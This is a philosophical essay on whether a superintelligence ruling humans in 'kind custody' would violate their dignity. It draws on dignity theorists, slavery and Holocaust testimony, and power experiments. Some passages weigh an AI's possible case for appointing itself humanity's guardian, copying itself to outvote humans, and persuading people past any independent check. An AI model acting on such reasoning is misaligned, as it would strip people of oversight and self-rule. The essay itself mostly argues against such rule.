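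On the graded view, status rises with the capacities that ground it. A superintelligence with much greater capacities would rank above us, but clever people would also rank above slow-witted ones, which is the result Lee and George objected to. A version with steps avoids this because everyone on a step has equal status, just as all points inside Rawls's circle are equally inside it, but there may be another step above ours. Jeff McMahan thinks this possibility is hard to dismiss. If persons rank above animals because of their psychological capacities, a being whose capacities exceeded ours by as much might rank above persons.

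Nicholas Agar thinks that such "post-persons" are probably possible. Stones have no moral status, mice have some and persons have more, and he sees no good reason to think the series stops with us. We can't say what the next step would be, just as a mouse couldn't describe moral reasoning. In a 2013 article, he concluded that creating post-persons would be wrong because they might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own benefit, much as many of us think we may sacrifice laboratory animals.

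Agar's series is short, and Buchanan has a reason for ending it at persons. Unlike a mouse in a scientist's experiment, a human can ask a superintelligence for its reasons, understand at least some of them and reject them. Anyone who thinks, with Kant, that a person's dignity has no equivalent must also deny that any amount of benefit to a higher being could make up for the loss of a human life. None of this proves that a higher step is impossible, and religious believers already accept that at least one being ranks above persons.

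If the threshold view is right, a superintelligence could not justly rank humans below itself, but it might still have a case for ruling them. Societies already take some decisions away from adults they judge incompetent. The bioethicist Daniel Wikler has asked whether a much cleverer majority could do the same to people whose intelligence would be normal today. An AI could likewise accept that humans were its moral equals and still appoint itself their guardian.

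The best answer is that competence has a threshold too, and people who reach it are entitled to run their own affairs. A financier who would manage her neighbour's bank account better than he does still may not take it over, so long as he manages it well enough. But how much competence is enough depends on how complicated life is. An AI could make law, money and medicine so intricate that no human could cope, but it would then have caused the incompetence it used to justify its rule.

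Equality could also put humans under an AI's power, because an AI could copy itself and claim a vote for each copy equal to any citizen's. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday, and asks how many votes it should get. Yampolskiy warns that if software had civil rights, it could copy itself until human votes no longer mattered.

If there is a moral status above that of persons, a superhuman AI might justly save itself before us in a fire. That would not entitle it to treat us however it liked. Dogs presumably rank below humans, yet in California someone who tortures a dog can go to prison for up to three years. Holding people in degrading custody would be wrong even if the AI outranked them all. Kind custody would be easier to defend, because the AI could argue that it was looking after lesser beings well, as a good owner looks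 after a dog. People could reply, using Cochrane's standard, that unlike dogs they can plan their own lives.

A superintelligence might also surpass us in what Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, calls dignity as a quality. This is something close to bearing, and he separates it from the dignity that grounds moral status. His account draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated the quality with composure, restraint and being out of reach of interference, and saw a good deal of it in cats. An AI that nobody could provoke or tamper with might have more of it than any human, while people in the AI's custody would have little because they would always be within its reach. But having more of this quality would not give the AI authority over people, just as it gives cats none.

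Only a being with the relevant features could have the higher status, and intelligence might not be one of them. On Schwitzgebel's assumption, a superintelligence without experiences might run the world and still rank far below the people it ruled. If it told them that it was conscious and had the higher status, they would have to take its word, and it would have an obvious interest in being believed.

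## Whether a machine can disrespect the people it rules

To violate someone's dignity is to treat them in a certain way, and a hurricane can kill people without treating them in any way. If a superintelligence is more like a hurricane than a king, the people it rules might be hungry or powerless, but it would not be violating their dignity.

### Whether only humans can humiliate

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit thinks that only humans can humiliate anyone, though they need not intend to. Margalit (2020), in *Upokorzenie*, a Polish translation of a chapter from his book *The Decent Society*, defines humiliation as behaviour or conditions that give people a sound reason to think their self-respect has been injured. He gives the example of Richard III, who was so deformed that dogs growled at the sight of him. Richard had good reason to lament his fate, but no reason to feel humiliated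 as long as nature was to blame.

Margalit is contrasting people with nature here, not with other agents. He adds that people who find old age or ugliness humiliating may be assuming that God directs nature and so is the one humiliating them. He doesn't explain why a non-human agent could not humiliate people. An AI that chose to put people in cages would be much more like that God than like a natural condition such as a birth defect.

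The German philosopher Rainer Forst (2011) argues similarly in *The Grounds of Critique* that poverty after a natural disaster need not violate anyone's dignity. Poverty violates dignity when others, and in particular other human beings, force people to live in it or could end it and don't. The phrase "in particular" leaves open whether something other than a human could violate dignity. Forst's main reason is that the poor do not count with those who could help them, and they might equally fail to count with an AI.

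Etinson sees no reason to agree with either of them that only humans can humiliate, though his example is dementia rather than machines. Many people regard the memory loss it causes as a terrible humiliation, although nobody inflicts it on the patient. If he is right, even a mindless machine could humiliate people by leaving them in filth. They would lose respectability, but that alone would not violate their dignity, because the machine might be no more able to wrong anyone than dementia is.

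### What an insult requires

An agent that insults people presumably has some attitude towards them. Etinson uses a definition on which an attitude is a set of dispositions to perceive, feel, deliberate and act in certain ways towards someone. A superintelligence could have all of these except perhaps the disposition to feel. Suppose it reads every report from other machines but throws away human testimony unread because humans wrote it. If a magistrate did this, we would call it contempt without asking what he felt. It seems reasonable to say the same of the AI, though anyone who thinks contempt has to be felt will disagree.

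The attitude an act expresses depends on the agent's reasons as well as its dispositions. Etinson borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which someone telephones a sick relative. The call expresses care if the caller is worried about her, but malice if he hates her and hopes to enjoy hearing how weak she sounds. An AI's reasons might be harder to discover than the caller's, but if it acts for reasons, its acts can express attitudes too.

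Even among humans, disrespect may not require hostile feelings. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit as saying that we can ignore the intentions of clerks, police and prison wardens when we ask whether their actions are degrading. Those officials are human, but if a prison replaced its wardens with machines one at a time and kept its rules, cells and strip searches, it would be odd for the searches to stop being degrading when the last warden left.

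Lukes also asks how to decide whether a practice humiliates people when its meaning is disputed. Margalit would presume in favour of a vulnerable minority's own interpretation of gestures directed at it. Everyone in the AI's custody would be vulnerable, so this presumption would favour the humans' interpretation over the AI's. But the presumption only concerns what a gesture means, so it can't show that the AI is capable of making one.

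To disrespect someone, an agent also needs some grasp of human norms, since what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. A man who tells a colleague a sexist joke can insult her without realising it, because he could have known better, but a parrot that repeats the joke insults nobody. A superintelligence would probably understand human customs better than we do, so it could not claim ignorance if it put families behind glass and sent other families to look at them.

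An AI is most likely to fail the condition of being answerable for its reasons. A man with advanced dementia may swear at his nurse in fluent English, and she probably won't take it as an insult, because he can no longer consider why he should stop. An AI might understand every reason people gave it and still be unable to give any of them weight. For example, if its design made it maximise the output of some product whatever anyone said, it would know that its rule was degrading but be unable to treat that as a reason to change.

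Human psychopaths are a difficult comparison. A psychopath who tortures people, understands their suffering and doesn't care surely degrades them. But most of us assume he could have stopped, and it is less clear that this AI could.

An agent is answerable if it can recognise a good reason to stop what it is doing and act on that reason, even if nobody can punish it. If being answerable depended on punishment, a dictator would stop violating people's dignity as soon as he had abolished the courts. An AI that nobody can remove might be answerable in this sense.

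### Indifference as an insult

An AI that is indifferent to the people in its custody isn't expressing anything to them. Etinson describes a driver who cuts someone off in rush-hour traffic because he wants to get home. This is rude, but it doesn't attack the other person's dignity, since the driver doesn't care whom he cuts off. Etinson also quotes the philosopher Daniel Statman, who thinks that humiliation is often unwarranted when nobody intended it. An AI that flooded or froze a valley for its own purposes might seem to be like the driver, but on a much larger scale.

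But most drivers would brake to avoid killing someone. Suppose the AI moves the power stations that keep a valley warm, knows that four thousand farmers will freeze, and gives this no weight. In Forst's view, people's dignity is violated precisely by their being ignored, not counting and being "invisible" when it comes to justifying how others treat them. Etinson says in a footnote that indifference to the plight of the poor would be an offence even in a society that attached no stigma to poverty.

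Indifference is therefore an insult when it comes from an agent that knows about people and ought to take them into account. If the AI can respond to reasons, the farmers have grounds to complain about how it treats them. Otherwise they have only been unlucky, like people whose river changes course.

As long as the power stations stay where they are, the farmers have less to complain about. Most of us hardly think about strangers on other continents, and this doesn't usually violate their dignity. But the AI has power over the farmers, and we don't rule those strangers. People it keeps as a reserve have a clearer grievance, because it has considered them and classed them as stock.

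### "I am not a Dog"

Darwall's account of dignity explains why being answerable matters so much. He thinks dignity is the authority to make claims on one another, and that people have it because they can hold others responsible and answer for themselves. In his review of Michael Rosen's book on dignity, he gives the example of the right not to be tortured. Someone with this right can demand that nobody torture them, hold a torturer accountable, ask for compensation and even forgive. It makes no sense to forgive something that can't answer for what it does, such as the sun for a sunburn. So one test of whether an AI can violate people's dignity is whether it would make sense for them to forgive it.

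Many philosophers trace the link between dignity and rights to Kant, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall credits Pufendorf, who wrote a century earlier. In 1672 Pufendorf observed that the most effective reply to an arrogant man's insults is usually "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The speaker claims a standing and reminds the arrogant man that he claims it for himself too.

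A human couldn't say the last part of this to a superintelligence, because the AI is not a man. Darwall's version doesn't depend on species, so a woman could tell the AI that she, like it, is someone who can make claims and answer them. If the AI really can do this, her reply is as good as it was in 1672, but otherwise it is as pointless as saying it to a wolf.

If Pufendorf was right about demands, the AI might commit itself to her standing by giving her orders. *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* (Korsgaard 2007) explains that, in Darwall's version, this happens when the speaker expects the other person to take the demand as a reason. An AI that issued laws with this expectation and then refused to hear complaints would contradict an assumption it had made in issuing them. But not every order carries this expectation. People tell their dogs to sit without holding them accountable, because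 they only want the dogs to sit. An AI's laws might be orders of the same kind, even if it worded them politely.

### An AI that hears every complaint

Suppose an AI refuses to let a village build a dam. When a farmer asks why, it explains the geology, answers her follow-up questions and suggests a better site. It has twice changed its mind after similar conversations. It responds to every complaint this way, but nobody can force it to grant a request.

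On Darwall's account, the farmer keeps her authority even if she can't enforce it, much as a lender who hasn't been repaid is still owed the money. Whether the AI violates that authority depends on how it takes her complaint. A good vet changes a spaniel's treatment when it whimpers, but he takes the whimper as evidence of pain, not as a claim on him. The AI might be taking the farmer's complaint the same way. A demand that she has every right to make but that is bad for her would be a better test than the dam. For example, she might tell the AI to stop reading her letters when it has been using them to spot early signs of illness. If it stops because the letters are hers, it is treating her as someone with authority over it.

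For Forst, having dignity means having a right to justification, so anyone whose action or rule affects a person in a morally relevant way owes that person reasons. Those reasons must meet tests of reciprocity and generality. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim something they deny to others, or simply assume that others share their values and interests. Generality means that everyone affected must be able to object, and that the reasons must be ones they could all share. Forst doesn't make this right depend on the ability to argue, since that would exclude infants and some disabled people.

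The AI in the example does well on generality, because it hears every objection, but less well on reciprocity, because it claims a power to override others that it allows nobody else. It could reply that it needs this power to prevent disasters, and the farmer might even agree. But Forst also wants people at risk of disadvantage to have a veto over the basic rights and claims in their society, and he insists that institutions must secure it. An AI that nobody can force to comply gives people a hearing but no veto, and in Forst's terms they are not "co-creators" of the institutions that bind them.

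The quality of the AI's answers could itself be a problem. Forst understands power as the ability to shape what other people accept as justified, and he thinks it becomes domination when people have scarcely any alternatives to consider. A superintelligence could probably find an argument that would satisfy the farmer whether or not the dam was dangerous. Without an independent way to check its answers, she couldn't tell whether it had justified its decision to her or only got her to accept it. She would have no such way if the AI's experts were the only ones good enough to do the checking.

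Etinson's example of an ordinary bicycle theft counts against both Darwall's and Forst's accounts as general theories, since the thief ignores the owner's claim and gives her no justification. The example matters less for custody, because Forst is mainly concerned with people who have to live under rule that nobody has adequately justified to them, and custody is rule on the largest possible scale.

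### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. A dog may be free to roam the house, but only because its owner allows it. Sparrow's argument is mainly about freedom. He shares Pettit's view that people who can choose only with someone else's permission are unfree. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the government has to listen to citizens and that they can check it if its reasons don't convince them. The AI that explained its decision about the dam listens to people, but they can't check it.

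However, a person can be unfree without anyone violating her dignity, as a woman serving a fair sentence for fraud may be. To get from unfreedom to indignity, Sparrow needs a reason to think that holding power over people disrespects them.

Sparrow bases part of his answer on Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He notes that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and looking into its cameras would not reassure anyone. He thinks people would have a strong incentive to pander to the AI, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them. Many women and employees already know what it is like to watch the moods of someone who could make their lives miserable.

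Pandering would damage people's bearing and probably their felt dignity. Kant thought that people have a duty not to flatter, beg or be servile. But whether people would pander depends on how the AI behaves. If it had never rewarded flattery or punished rudeness in three hundred years, people might swear at it without worrying. They would pass the eyeball test and still be entirely in its power. Sparrow accepts that the test shows whether people feel dominated, and that it shows whether they are dominated only if they understand their relationships accurately.

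A more promising answer is that leaving people at your mercy can itself be disrespectful. Humphries (2021) argues that respect for people's agency implies an ideal of non-vulnerability. If a neighbour has a copy of your front-door key and won't give it back, that is an affront even if he has never used it and probably never will, because he has claimed a say over who can enter your home. An AI that could make itself removable and chose not to would treat people the same way. If it could not give up its power, that power would be more like a neighbour's height, which isn't an affront because he can't change it.

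Margalit considers an extreme version of this thought, in which an imaginary anarchist claims that any lasting institution with power over people humiliates them, even if it never uses force. Margalit answers that humans can't live without society, or have a stable society without institutions, so merely having institutions can't be humiliating. This defense wouldn't extend to rule by a superintelligence, because humans have long lived without one.

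### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) points out that Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God as well. Nobody could overthrow a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, or look such a being in the eye as an equal. So if we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, we shouldn't want God to exist either. Many people do want God to exist, including some who don't believe in God, and Luck thinks they should reject the idea that we ought to want as much freedom as possible.

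Luck supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a superintelligence has helped people become rich and decadent, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other the AI stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the AI dominates people in it. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nobody could dominate us for the right reasons.

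This is a good argument about freedom, and it also shows that overruling people doesn't always insult them. Police who stop a man from burning down his neighbour's house don't treat him as an inferior. If anything, they treat him as responsible for what he was about to do. But the AI in Luck's example acts to protect others, so the example doesn't show that an AI could overrule people for their own good without insulting them. The AI in kind custody can overrule them for any reason.

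The comparison with God also leaves out that a superintelligence would have its power because some people built it. If God exists, no group of humans put God in charge of the rest, so being subject to God doesn't reflect anyone's low opinion of anyone else. Luck isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us, and argues only that the loss of freedom need not be a reason to regret its existence.

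### Guardians for competent adults

Parents dominate their children, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the children's dignity. Luck cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that raising children without domination would mean giving up more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as they can while still raising them properly. Luck admits that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, so the comparison shows only that domination is sometimes permissible.

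Guardianship fits the facts about a five-year-old child and is supposed to end, so it doesn't insult her. If her parents still chose her clothes and opened her post when she was forty, they would be insulting her, even if they chose well. Margalit finds paternalism especially humiliating because it treats people as immature. Forst rules it out because, in his view, nobody may simply claim to speak for other people's "real" interests.

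Some paternalism towards adults may be compatible with respect. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that, contrary to a common view, respecting a competent adult's will does not always mean doing what he wants, because he wants it, when only his own good is at stake. *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between people who are wrong by a standard they could come to accept through deliberation and people who are wrong by some other standard. A doctor who hides a patient's cigarettes may be acting on a judgment the patient would accept after half an hour of honest thought. This seems less insulting than hiding his Bible because the doctor considers religion a waste of time.

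A vast gap in ability could make this distinction hard to apply. If the AI moves a village for reasons the villagers could follow, given a patient and clear explanation, it is acting rather like the doctor. But some of its reasons might be beyond any human, however long it explained them. The villagers could then never come to accept its standard for themselves, and its care for them would be more like a vet's.

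The AI might answer that its opinion of humans is true, and it does know better than they do. Holding a true opinion of someone is not an insult, but acting on it can be. A grandmaster who reaches over a stranger's shoulder in the park and moves his bishop is right about the move, but she still offends him because it isn't her game.

Adults already rely on people whose reasoning they can't follow. Airline passengers trust pilots, and patients trust anaesthetists, without becoming their wards. Adults keep their dignity when they rely on others this way because they choose whom to trust and can withdraw that trust. A very large gap in ability therefore gives people a strong reason to ask the AI for advice and usually to take it, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to make its advice compulsory. The exception is perhaps when one person's mistake would kill many others, but then the AI would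 be protecting the others, not acting as the person's guardian.

### The people who built it

If a superintelligence can't respond to reasons, it can't disrespect anyone, but people in its custody might still have someone to blame. A landmine has no attitude towards the child who steps on it, but the soldiers who laid it beside a school do. Margalit says conditions that result from what humans do or fail to do can humiliate people, and this custody would result from humans building an AI they couldn't control.

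Some people who build a superintelligence that ends up ruling humans might honestly believe, after careful work, that they would keep control. If they were wrong, they would have done enormous harm without necessarily showing contempt for anyone. In that respect they would resemble the teenagers in Etinson's example who broke a shop window for fun, though the builders' intentions would be much better. Other builders might expect to lose control and go ahead because they thought ordinary people were unfit to run the world. That attitude would be degrading even if the AI itself had no attitude toward people.

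For Forst, a builder can violate people's dignity without feeling contempt for them. Ignoring them in a matter that concerns them in essential ways is enough, and it is hard to think of a matter that concerns them more than being ruled by an AI. A company that knowingly risked putting everyone in an AI's custody without asking them would therefore violate their dignity before the AI had made any decisions, even if the AI later proved to be kind. Sparrow mocks the idea that people will invent whatever they can, which a builder might use to argue that someone else would have created the AI anyway. He points out that nobody worries about super-intelligent, genetically modified tapirs. If there is a real risk that AI research will lead to superintelligence, he thinks we should reconsider whether to do the research at all.

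The Future of Life Institute demands strong public support before anyone builds a superintelligence, which would go some way towards what Forst requires. But a majority could still impose custody on those who voted against it, and on people not yet born, who would have no vote and no way to reverse the result.

The voters' reasons would matter too. Forst says people renounce their dignity when they come to see themselves as inferiors rather than as equal members of the community of those who give and demand reasons. On his view, someone would renounce her dignity if she voted for custody because she thought humans deserved a master, but not if she did so because she thought everyone would otherwise die.

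Eventually the builders and the voters would all be dead. A woman born in the third century of custody could still have a complaint against them, just as a daughter can be insulted by her dead father's will if it leaves her nothing because she is a girl. Her complaint would be stronger about custody itself, which the builders caused, than about the particular conditions she lived in, which they may not have foreseen. If the AI could respond to reasons, she would also have a complaint against the AI, in the same way that a brutal prison guard is to blame for his beatings even though the governor is to blame for hiring him.

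## Dignity in slavery and in the concentration camps

No superintelligence has ever ruled anyone, so the closest evidence comes from people who lived under the nearly unlimited power of other humans. Former slaves and survivors of the Nazi camps described what that power did to their dignity. Their accounts conflict, partly because they meant different things by "dignity".

### People without honour

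In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compared slavery in societies from ancient Rome to the American South. He didn't define it as owning people, because many societies have sold people who were not slaves, such as brides. First Things' *Un-Peculiar Institution* quotes his definition of slavery as the "permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". (Natally alienated people have no recognised ties to their parents, children or ancestors.)

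Dishonour meant that a slave had no honour for anyone to injure. In early Wales, a man who hurt a slave had to pay compensation to the slave's master. Among the Germanic peoples, a free man might die for insulting someone, but a slave could insult anyone because nothing he said could damage a free person's honour.

Slavery among the Mende of West Africa is probably the closest parallel to kind custody. According to Patterson, the Mende treated slaves so well that outsiders could hardly tell who was free. But slaves had to cringe when greeting their masters, and although the Mende greatly respected old age, they treated even elderly slaves as minors. These slaves had much of what makes a condition dignified, but very little standing. People in kind custody might do better, since there would be no free humans to cringe to, but comfort alone would not give them standing.

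Patterson also denied that any legal code had treated slaves as things. Slave societies held slaves responsible for their crimes, and only people can be held responsible. If Pufendorf was right that we treat people as accountable whenever we make demands on them, masters relied on a status they refused to honour, so slaves suffered a violation of their dignity as well as a loss of standing. An AI might avoid this contradiction by steering people without holding them responsible for anything.

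### Whether slaves believed their masters

Patterson found "absolutely no evidence" that any group of slaves had ever accepted their masters' view of them as degraded. He thought they felt the dishonour acutely and wanted dignity all the more because they lacked it. Both claims are about felt dignity, and they are compatible because a person can feel an insult without agreeing with it.

One of his examples is a captive of the Tupinamba in South America, who kept slaves as trophies for up to fifteen years before eating them. The captive told a missionary that he did not much mind being eaten, but did mind that he could not take revenge first. He was an important man's son, and now that he had no paint or feathers he wanted to be dead. He knew he had lost his standing, but he evidently didn't think he deserved to lose it.

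The evidence for Patterson's conclusion is thin, because few slaves could leave a record of what they thought, and those who did were probably unusual. Masters' reports don't help much either, since slaves had good reasons to behave as their masters expected. Wyatt-Brown (1988) describes Ibrahima, a Fulani warrior enslaved in Mississippi, who learned to act subserviently but kept his independent judgment. The Fulani also kept slaves and considered them coarse and shameless by nature, so Ibrahima would have known the masters' view before he was enslaved.

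Slaves also gave one another the standing that their masters refused them. Brown (2009) argues that historians have relied too heavily on Patterson's idea that slaves were socially dead. His main example is a funeral aboard the slave ship *Hudibras*, which he treats as a political act in which the captives struggled to define themselves as social beings with a past. This fits Killmister's view that people can have human dignity because others recognise it, even if those in power do not.

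Even Harriet Jacobs, who had been a slave herself, wrote of "the depth of [slaves'] degradation". In the same passage, quoted in Oxford University Press (2006), she calls slavery a curse to white people too, because it made the fathers cruel and the sons violent. She seems to be describing what slavery did to people's lives and characters, not their worth. In the Vatican's terms, slaves lost much of their social dignity, while their owners lost moral dignity through their own actions.

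### Douglass and the slave-breaker

Frederick Douglass thought that a slave could lose something more essential, and that he himself had regained it in a fight. In *Covey, the Negro Breaker*, he recounts that his master sent him on 1 January 1834 to work for Edward Covey, a farmer known for breaking the will of slaves. After six months of beatings he hid in the woods, where he would gladly have exchanged his manhood for "the brutehood of an ox".

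In a later chapter of the same memoir, published online by Teaching American History, Douglass describes his return. Before dawn on the Monday, Covey grabbed his leg in the stable and tried to tie him up, and Douglass took him by the throat. They fought for about two hours. Douglass mostly defended himself, though he kicked Covey's cousin hard enough to put him out of the fight. Covey ordered a hired slave called Bill to help, but Bill replied that his master had sent him there to work, not to help whip Frederick. Caroline, a slave whom Covey owned, also refused, and Covey hit her for it. Covey then gave up, and he never whipped Douglass again in the remaining six months, although Maryland law allowed the authorities to hang a slave for resisting his master.

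Douglass concluded that a man without force "is without the essential dignity of humanity". He wrote that people can pity a helpless man but can't honour him, and that even their pity won't last long if he shows no signs of power.

Taken literally, Douglass's claim would mean that helpless people have no dignity to violate. He can't have believed that in every sense of "dignity", because he plainly thought Covey wronged Caroline, who was at Covey's mercy. His explanation is about honour, which depends on what other people can bring themselves to feel. He also says the fight with Covey revived his self-respect and his sense of manhood. So the dignity he lost and regained was a mixture of standing, bearing and felt dignity, and he had his inner worth all along.

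It is less clear how much force a person needs. Douglass was still a slave "in form" afterwards, as he put it, and he thought the real change was that he no longer feared death. Caroline took at least as great a risk by refusing an order, and she struck no one. If her refusal counts as a sign of power, dignity in Douglass's sense requires courage more than strength. But Douglass's resistance also succeeded, and he might have felt differently about it if Covey had fetched a gun.

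### Améry's appeal against a verdict

The Nazi and Soviet camps resembled slavery in many ways. *The Unfree*, a review of Patterson's book in Commentary, argues that totalitarian forced labour meets most of Patterson's criteria for slavery, including separation from family and relentless degradation. Jean Améry, an Austrian, fought back in Auschwitz as Douglass had on Covey's farm, but unlike Douglass, he lost the fight.

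Améry's Jewish father died in the First World War, his Catholic mother brought him up, and he didn't feel Jewish by religion or culture. In a Vienna coffeehouse in 1935, he read about Germany's Nuremberg Laws, which took away Jews' citizenship and banned them from marrying Germans. He decided that he was now "a dead man on leave". As Achtenberg (2016) reconstructs his reasoning in *Force Inside Identity*, once a society has degraded a group, others may kill its members, so dignity amounts to the right to live. Society grants or withdraws this right by agreement, and nobody can overturn the verdict just by thinking well of themselves. A degraded person has to accept that the verdict is a fact and then revolt against it.

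Améry's account of a fight in Auschwitz, quoted at length in *Absurd Dignity* (Anderson, 2016), is a stark example of standing. A prisoner foreman called Juszek hit Améry in the face over a trifle, and Améry punched him in the jaw. Juszek was much stronger and thrashed him, but Améry was satisfied because he felt that his human dignity lay in the punch.

If only society can grant dignity, it is hard to see how Améry could have regained his by losing a fight. Neither Juszek nor Germany had changed their view of Jews. Améry surely regained some felt dignity, and hitting a stronger man on principle is a fine example of dignified bearing, but neither is a right to live. He also described his resistance as an appeal against society's verdict. People appeal against verdicts they believe are wrong, so the comparison implies that something besides the verdict determines what people are owed. That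 might be inner worth, or at least a claim to the standing society had taken away.

Améry was less certain than this theory suggests. In *The Experience of Torture* (1966), he admits that he doesn't know exactly what human dignity is, or whether a person loses it when beaten by the police. He is sure only that with the first blow a person loses what he calls "trust in the world", the expectation that others will leave one's body alone or that someone will come to help.

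He also disagreed with Patterson about whether victims accept their persecutors' view of them. He wrote that many Jews gave in to the picture of themselves in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and that even in Auschwitz the prisoners accepted an ethnic ranking with Jews at the bottom. Améry defended those who gave in, arguing that they were acknowledging a social reality. Achtenberg objects that he overlooks the difference between knowing how the world ranks you and believing the ranking is right. Given this difference, Améry and Patterson are closer than they seem, because slaves certainly knew how their masters ranked them.

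Achtenberg notes that Améry later rejected the view that physical force is the way to regain dignity. Primo Levi, who was in the same camp, said that people who trade blows with the entire world achieve dignity but suffer greatly for it, because they are sure to lose.

### Prisoners who couldn't hit back

Most prisoners never hit a guard, but the literary scholar Terrence Des Pres thought many of them still kept their dignity. In *The Survivor* (1976), he described dignity as an inward resistance to control by outside forces, together with a sense of one's own innocence and worth. He found it in small acts such as washing, in camps where guards deliberately kept people covered in filth. This is felt dignity together with bearing, which guards could not grant but could make very hard to keep.

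One of his examples came from Levi's *If This Is a Man*. A former sergeant called Steinlauf scolded Levi for no longer washing. Washing in dirty water without soap did nothing for cleanliness or health, but Steinlauf said that prisoners still had the power to refuse their consent, and that it was the only power they had left. Levi admired this advice but could not quite adopt it. He doubted that any such system of rules could help him in a place like Auschwitz.

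Levi also described prisoners, called *Muselmänner* in camp slang, who no longer had the will to refuse anything and so could not follow the advice. Starved and exhausted, they marched and worked in silence, and Levi hesitated to call them living, or to call their death death. They had lost their bearing and probably their felt dignity. Anyone who bases inner worth on the agency a person can currently use would have to say that they had lost their inner worth too. With his title, Levi seems to ask readers whether these prisoners were still men, but the book would make little sense as an accusation if they were not.

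Prisoners could regain some of what they lost. LitCharts' *Survival in Auschwitz* describes how Levi's sense of his own humanity returned when the camp moved him from hard labour in the snow to a chemistry laboratory. Its return also made him ashamed, because he now saw how repugnant he looked to the German women who worked there. His felt dignity therefore depended a good deal on warmth, food and using his mind, which supports Nussbaum against the Stoics.

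Myers writes in *Jean Améry* that Améry agreed many years later that Orthodox Jews and committed Marxists had a better chance of surviving, or at least of dying with more dignity, because they could look beyond the camp. Améry had no such belief himself.

The writer Tzvetan Todorov described a last form of dignity for people with no choices left. In a passage reproduced in *One Definition Of Dignity* (2010), he says that preserving dignity means turning constraint into freedom, which in extreme cases can mean choosing to do what one is forced to do. At the least, a person can walk of their own accord to the death that others have prepared. Following Améry, he adds that a private decision isn't enough and must lead to an act that others could see.

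Others think this view is too flattering to death. A passage in Drisha's *Theological Justification in the Midst of Tragedy* (2022) holds that it makes no sense to speak of death's dignity in places like Auschwitz, where people died in thousands, and that dying is no triumph when staying alive is almost a miracle. Todorov might agree and still see a difference between walking to one's death and being dragged to it, but that difference is in how the victims carried themselves, not in what the killers owed them.

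### Losing every right and losing a community

Hannah Arendt fled Nazi Germany and spent many years stateless. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she wrote that people can lose all their so-called human rights without losing their human dignity, but that losing a political community expels them from humanity. She was thinking of refugees whom no state would accept. They might have food and even freedom of movement, but only through charity, and what they said and did no longer mattered to anyone.

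Her claim that people can keep their human dignity after being expelled from humanity is consistent if "humanity" means a community of people who matter to one another and dignity is a quality each person has. Expelled people then lose their standing, which is worse than losing any single right because they have nobody to complain to about losing their rights.

Arendt thought that slaves were better off than refugees in one respect, because their masters needed their labour and so they had a place in a human community, though a terrible one. Slaves as Patterson describes them, cut off from their ancestors and from all recognised honour, seem much closer to her refugees. The *Hudibras* funeral perhaps supports Arendt, since the captives were evidently still a community to one another, but they made that community themselves, and it did not depend on their masters' need for labour.

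Arendt's test gives an unclear result for kind custody under a superintelligence. People would have cities, courts and newspapers, and their words would matter to their neighbours. But Arendt wanted a community both willing and able to guarantee its members' rights, and human communities would be willing but unable to guarantee them against the AI. Like refugees in a generous country, everyone would depend on goodwill for their rights.

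### Experiments on powerlessness

Manfred Nowak interviewed many torture victims while he was the United Nations' special rapporteur on torture. In the foreword to *Humiliation, Degradation, Dehumanization* (Kaufmann, Kuch and colleagues, 2011), he suggests that it is absolute powerlessness that makes victims feel they have lost their dignity and humanity. His interviews can't separate the effect of powerlessness from that of pain, because the victims had suffered both.

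Psychologists can study powerlessness without pain, but only in very mild forms. *The Impact of Power on Humanity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in China. It distinguishes traits that seem basic to human nature, such as curiosity and warmth, from traits that set humans apart from animals, such as politeness and self-restraint.

In the first experiment, 104 students wrote about a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. They then rated how far statements such as "I felt like I was an object, not a human" applied to them. Scores were out of 7, with higher scores meaning that students felt more human. Those who wrote about being powerless averaged 5.29, and those who wrote about having power averaged 5.74. Power accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores after allowing for mood and gender (η² = .11).

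The second experiment paired 80 adults and made one member of each pair the leader of a building task. The leader would also decide how to split the pair's fee. Before the task began, subordinates rated themselves lower on basic human traits than leaders rated themselves (1.91 against 2.17, η² = .07). They also expected the leaders to see them as having fewer of the traits that separate people from animals (1.73 against 1.95, η² = .07).

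In the third study, 240 adults sat in a boss's chair, in a visitor's chair facing it, or in ordinary chairs in another room. Those in the visitor's chair averaged 2.04 for basic human traits, while the other two groups each averaged 2.19 (η² = .05). So it seems that lacking power lowered the scores and having power did not raise them.

These results concern felt dignity, and may not even show that people felt less human. The lists in the second and third experiments included human faults, such as jealousy and rudeness. Someone who felt like a machine or an animal should claim fewer faults as well as fewer virtues. But the subordinates claimed about as many faults as the leaders, and people in the visitor's chair claimed more faults such as rudeness than those in ordinary chairs. These figures look very much like people thinking slightly less of themselves, though Yang and colleagues conclude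 that a negative self-image does not explain their findings.

The third experiment also had participants sit in open or cramped postures, a method taken partly from a well-known study of "power poses". When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated that study with 200 people in 2015, the poses again made people feel more powerful but did not produce the changes in hormones and risk-taking that the original reported. This result gives some support for using posture to make people feel powerful or powerless, but not for any large effect on behaviour.

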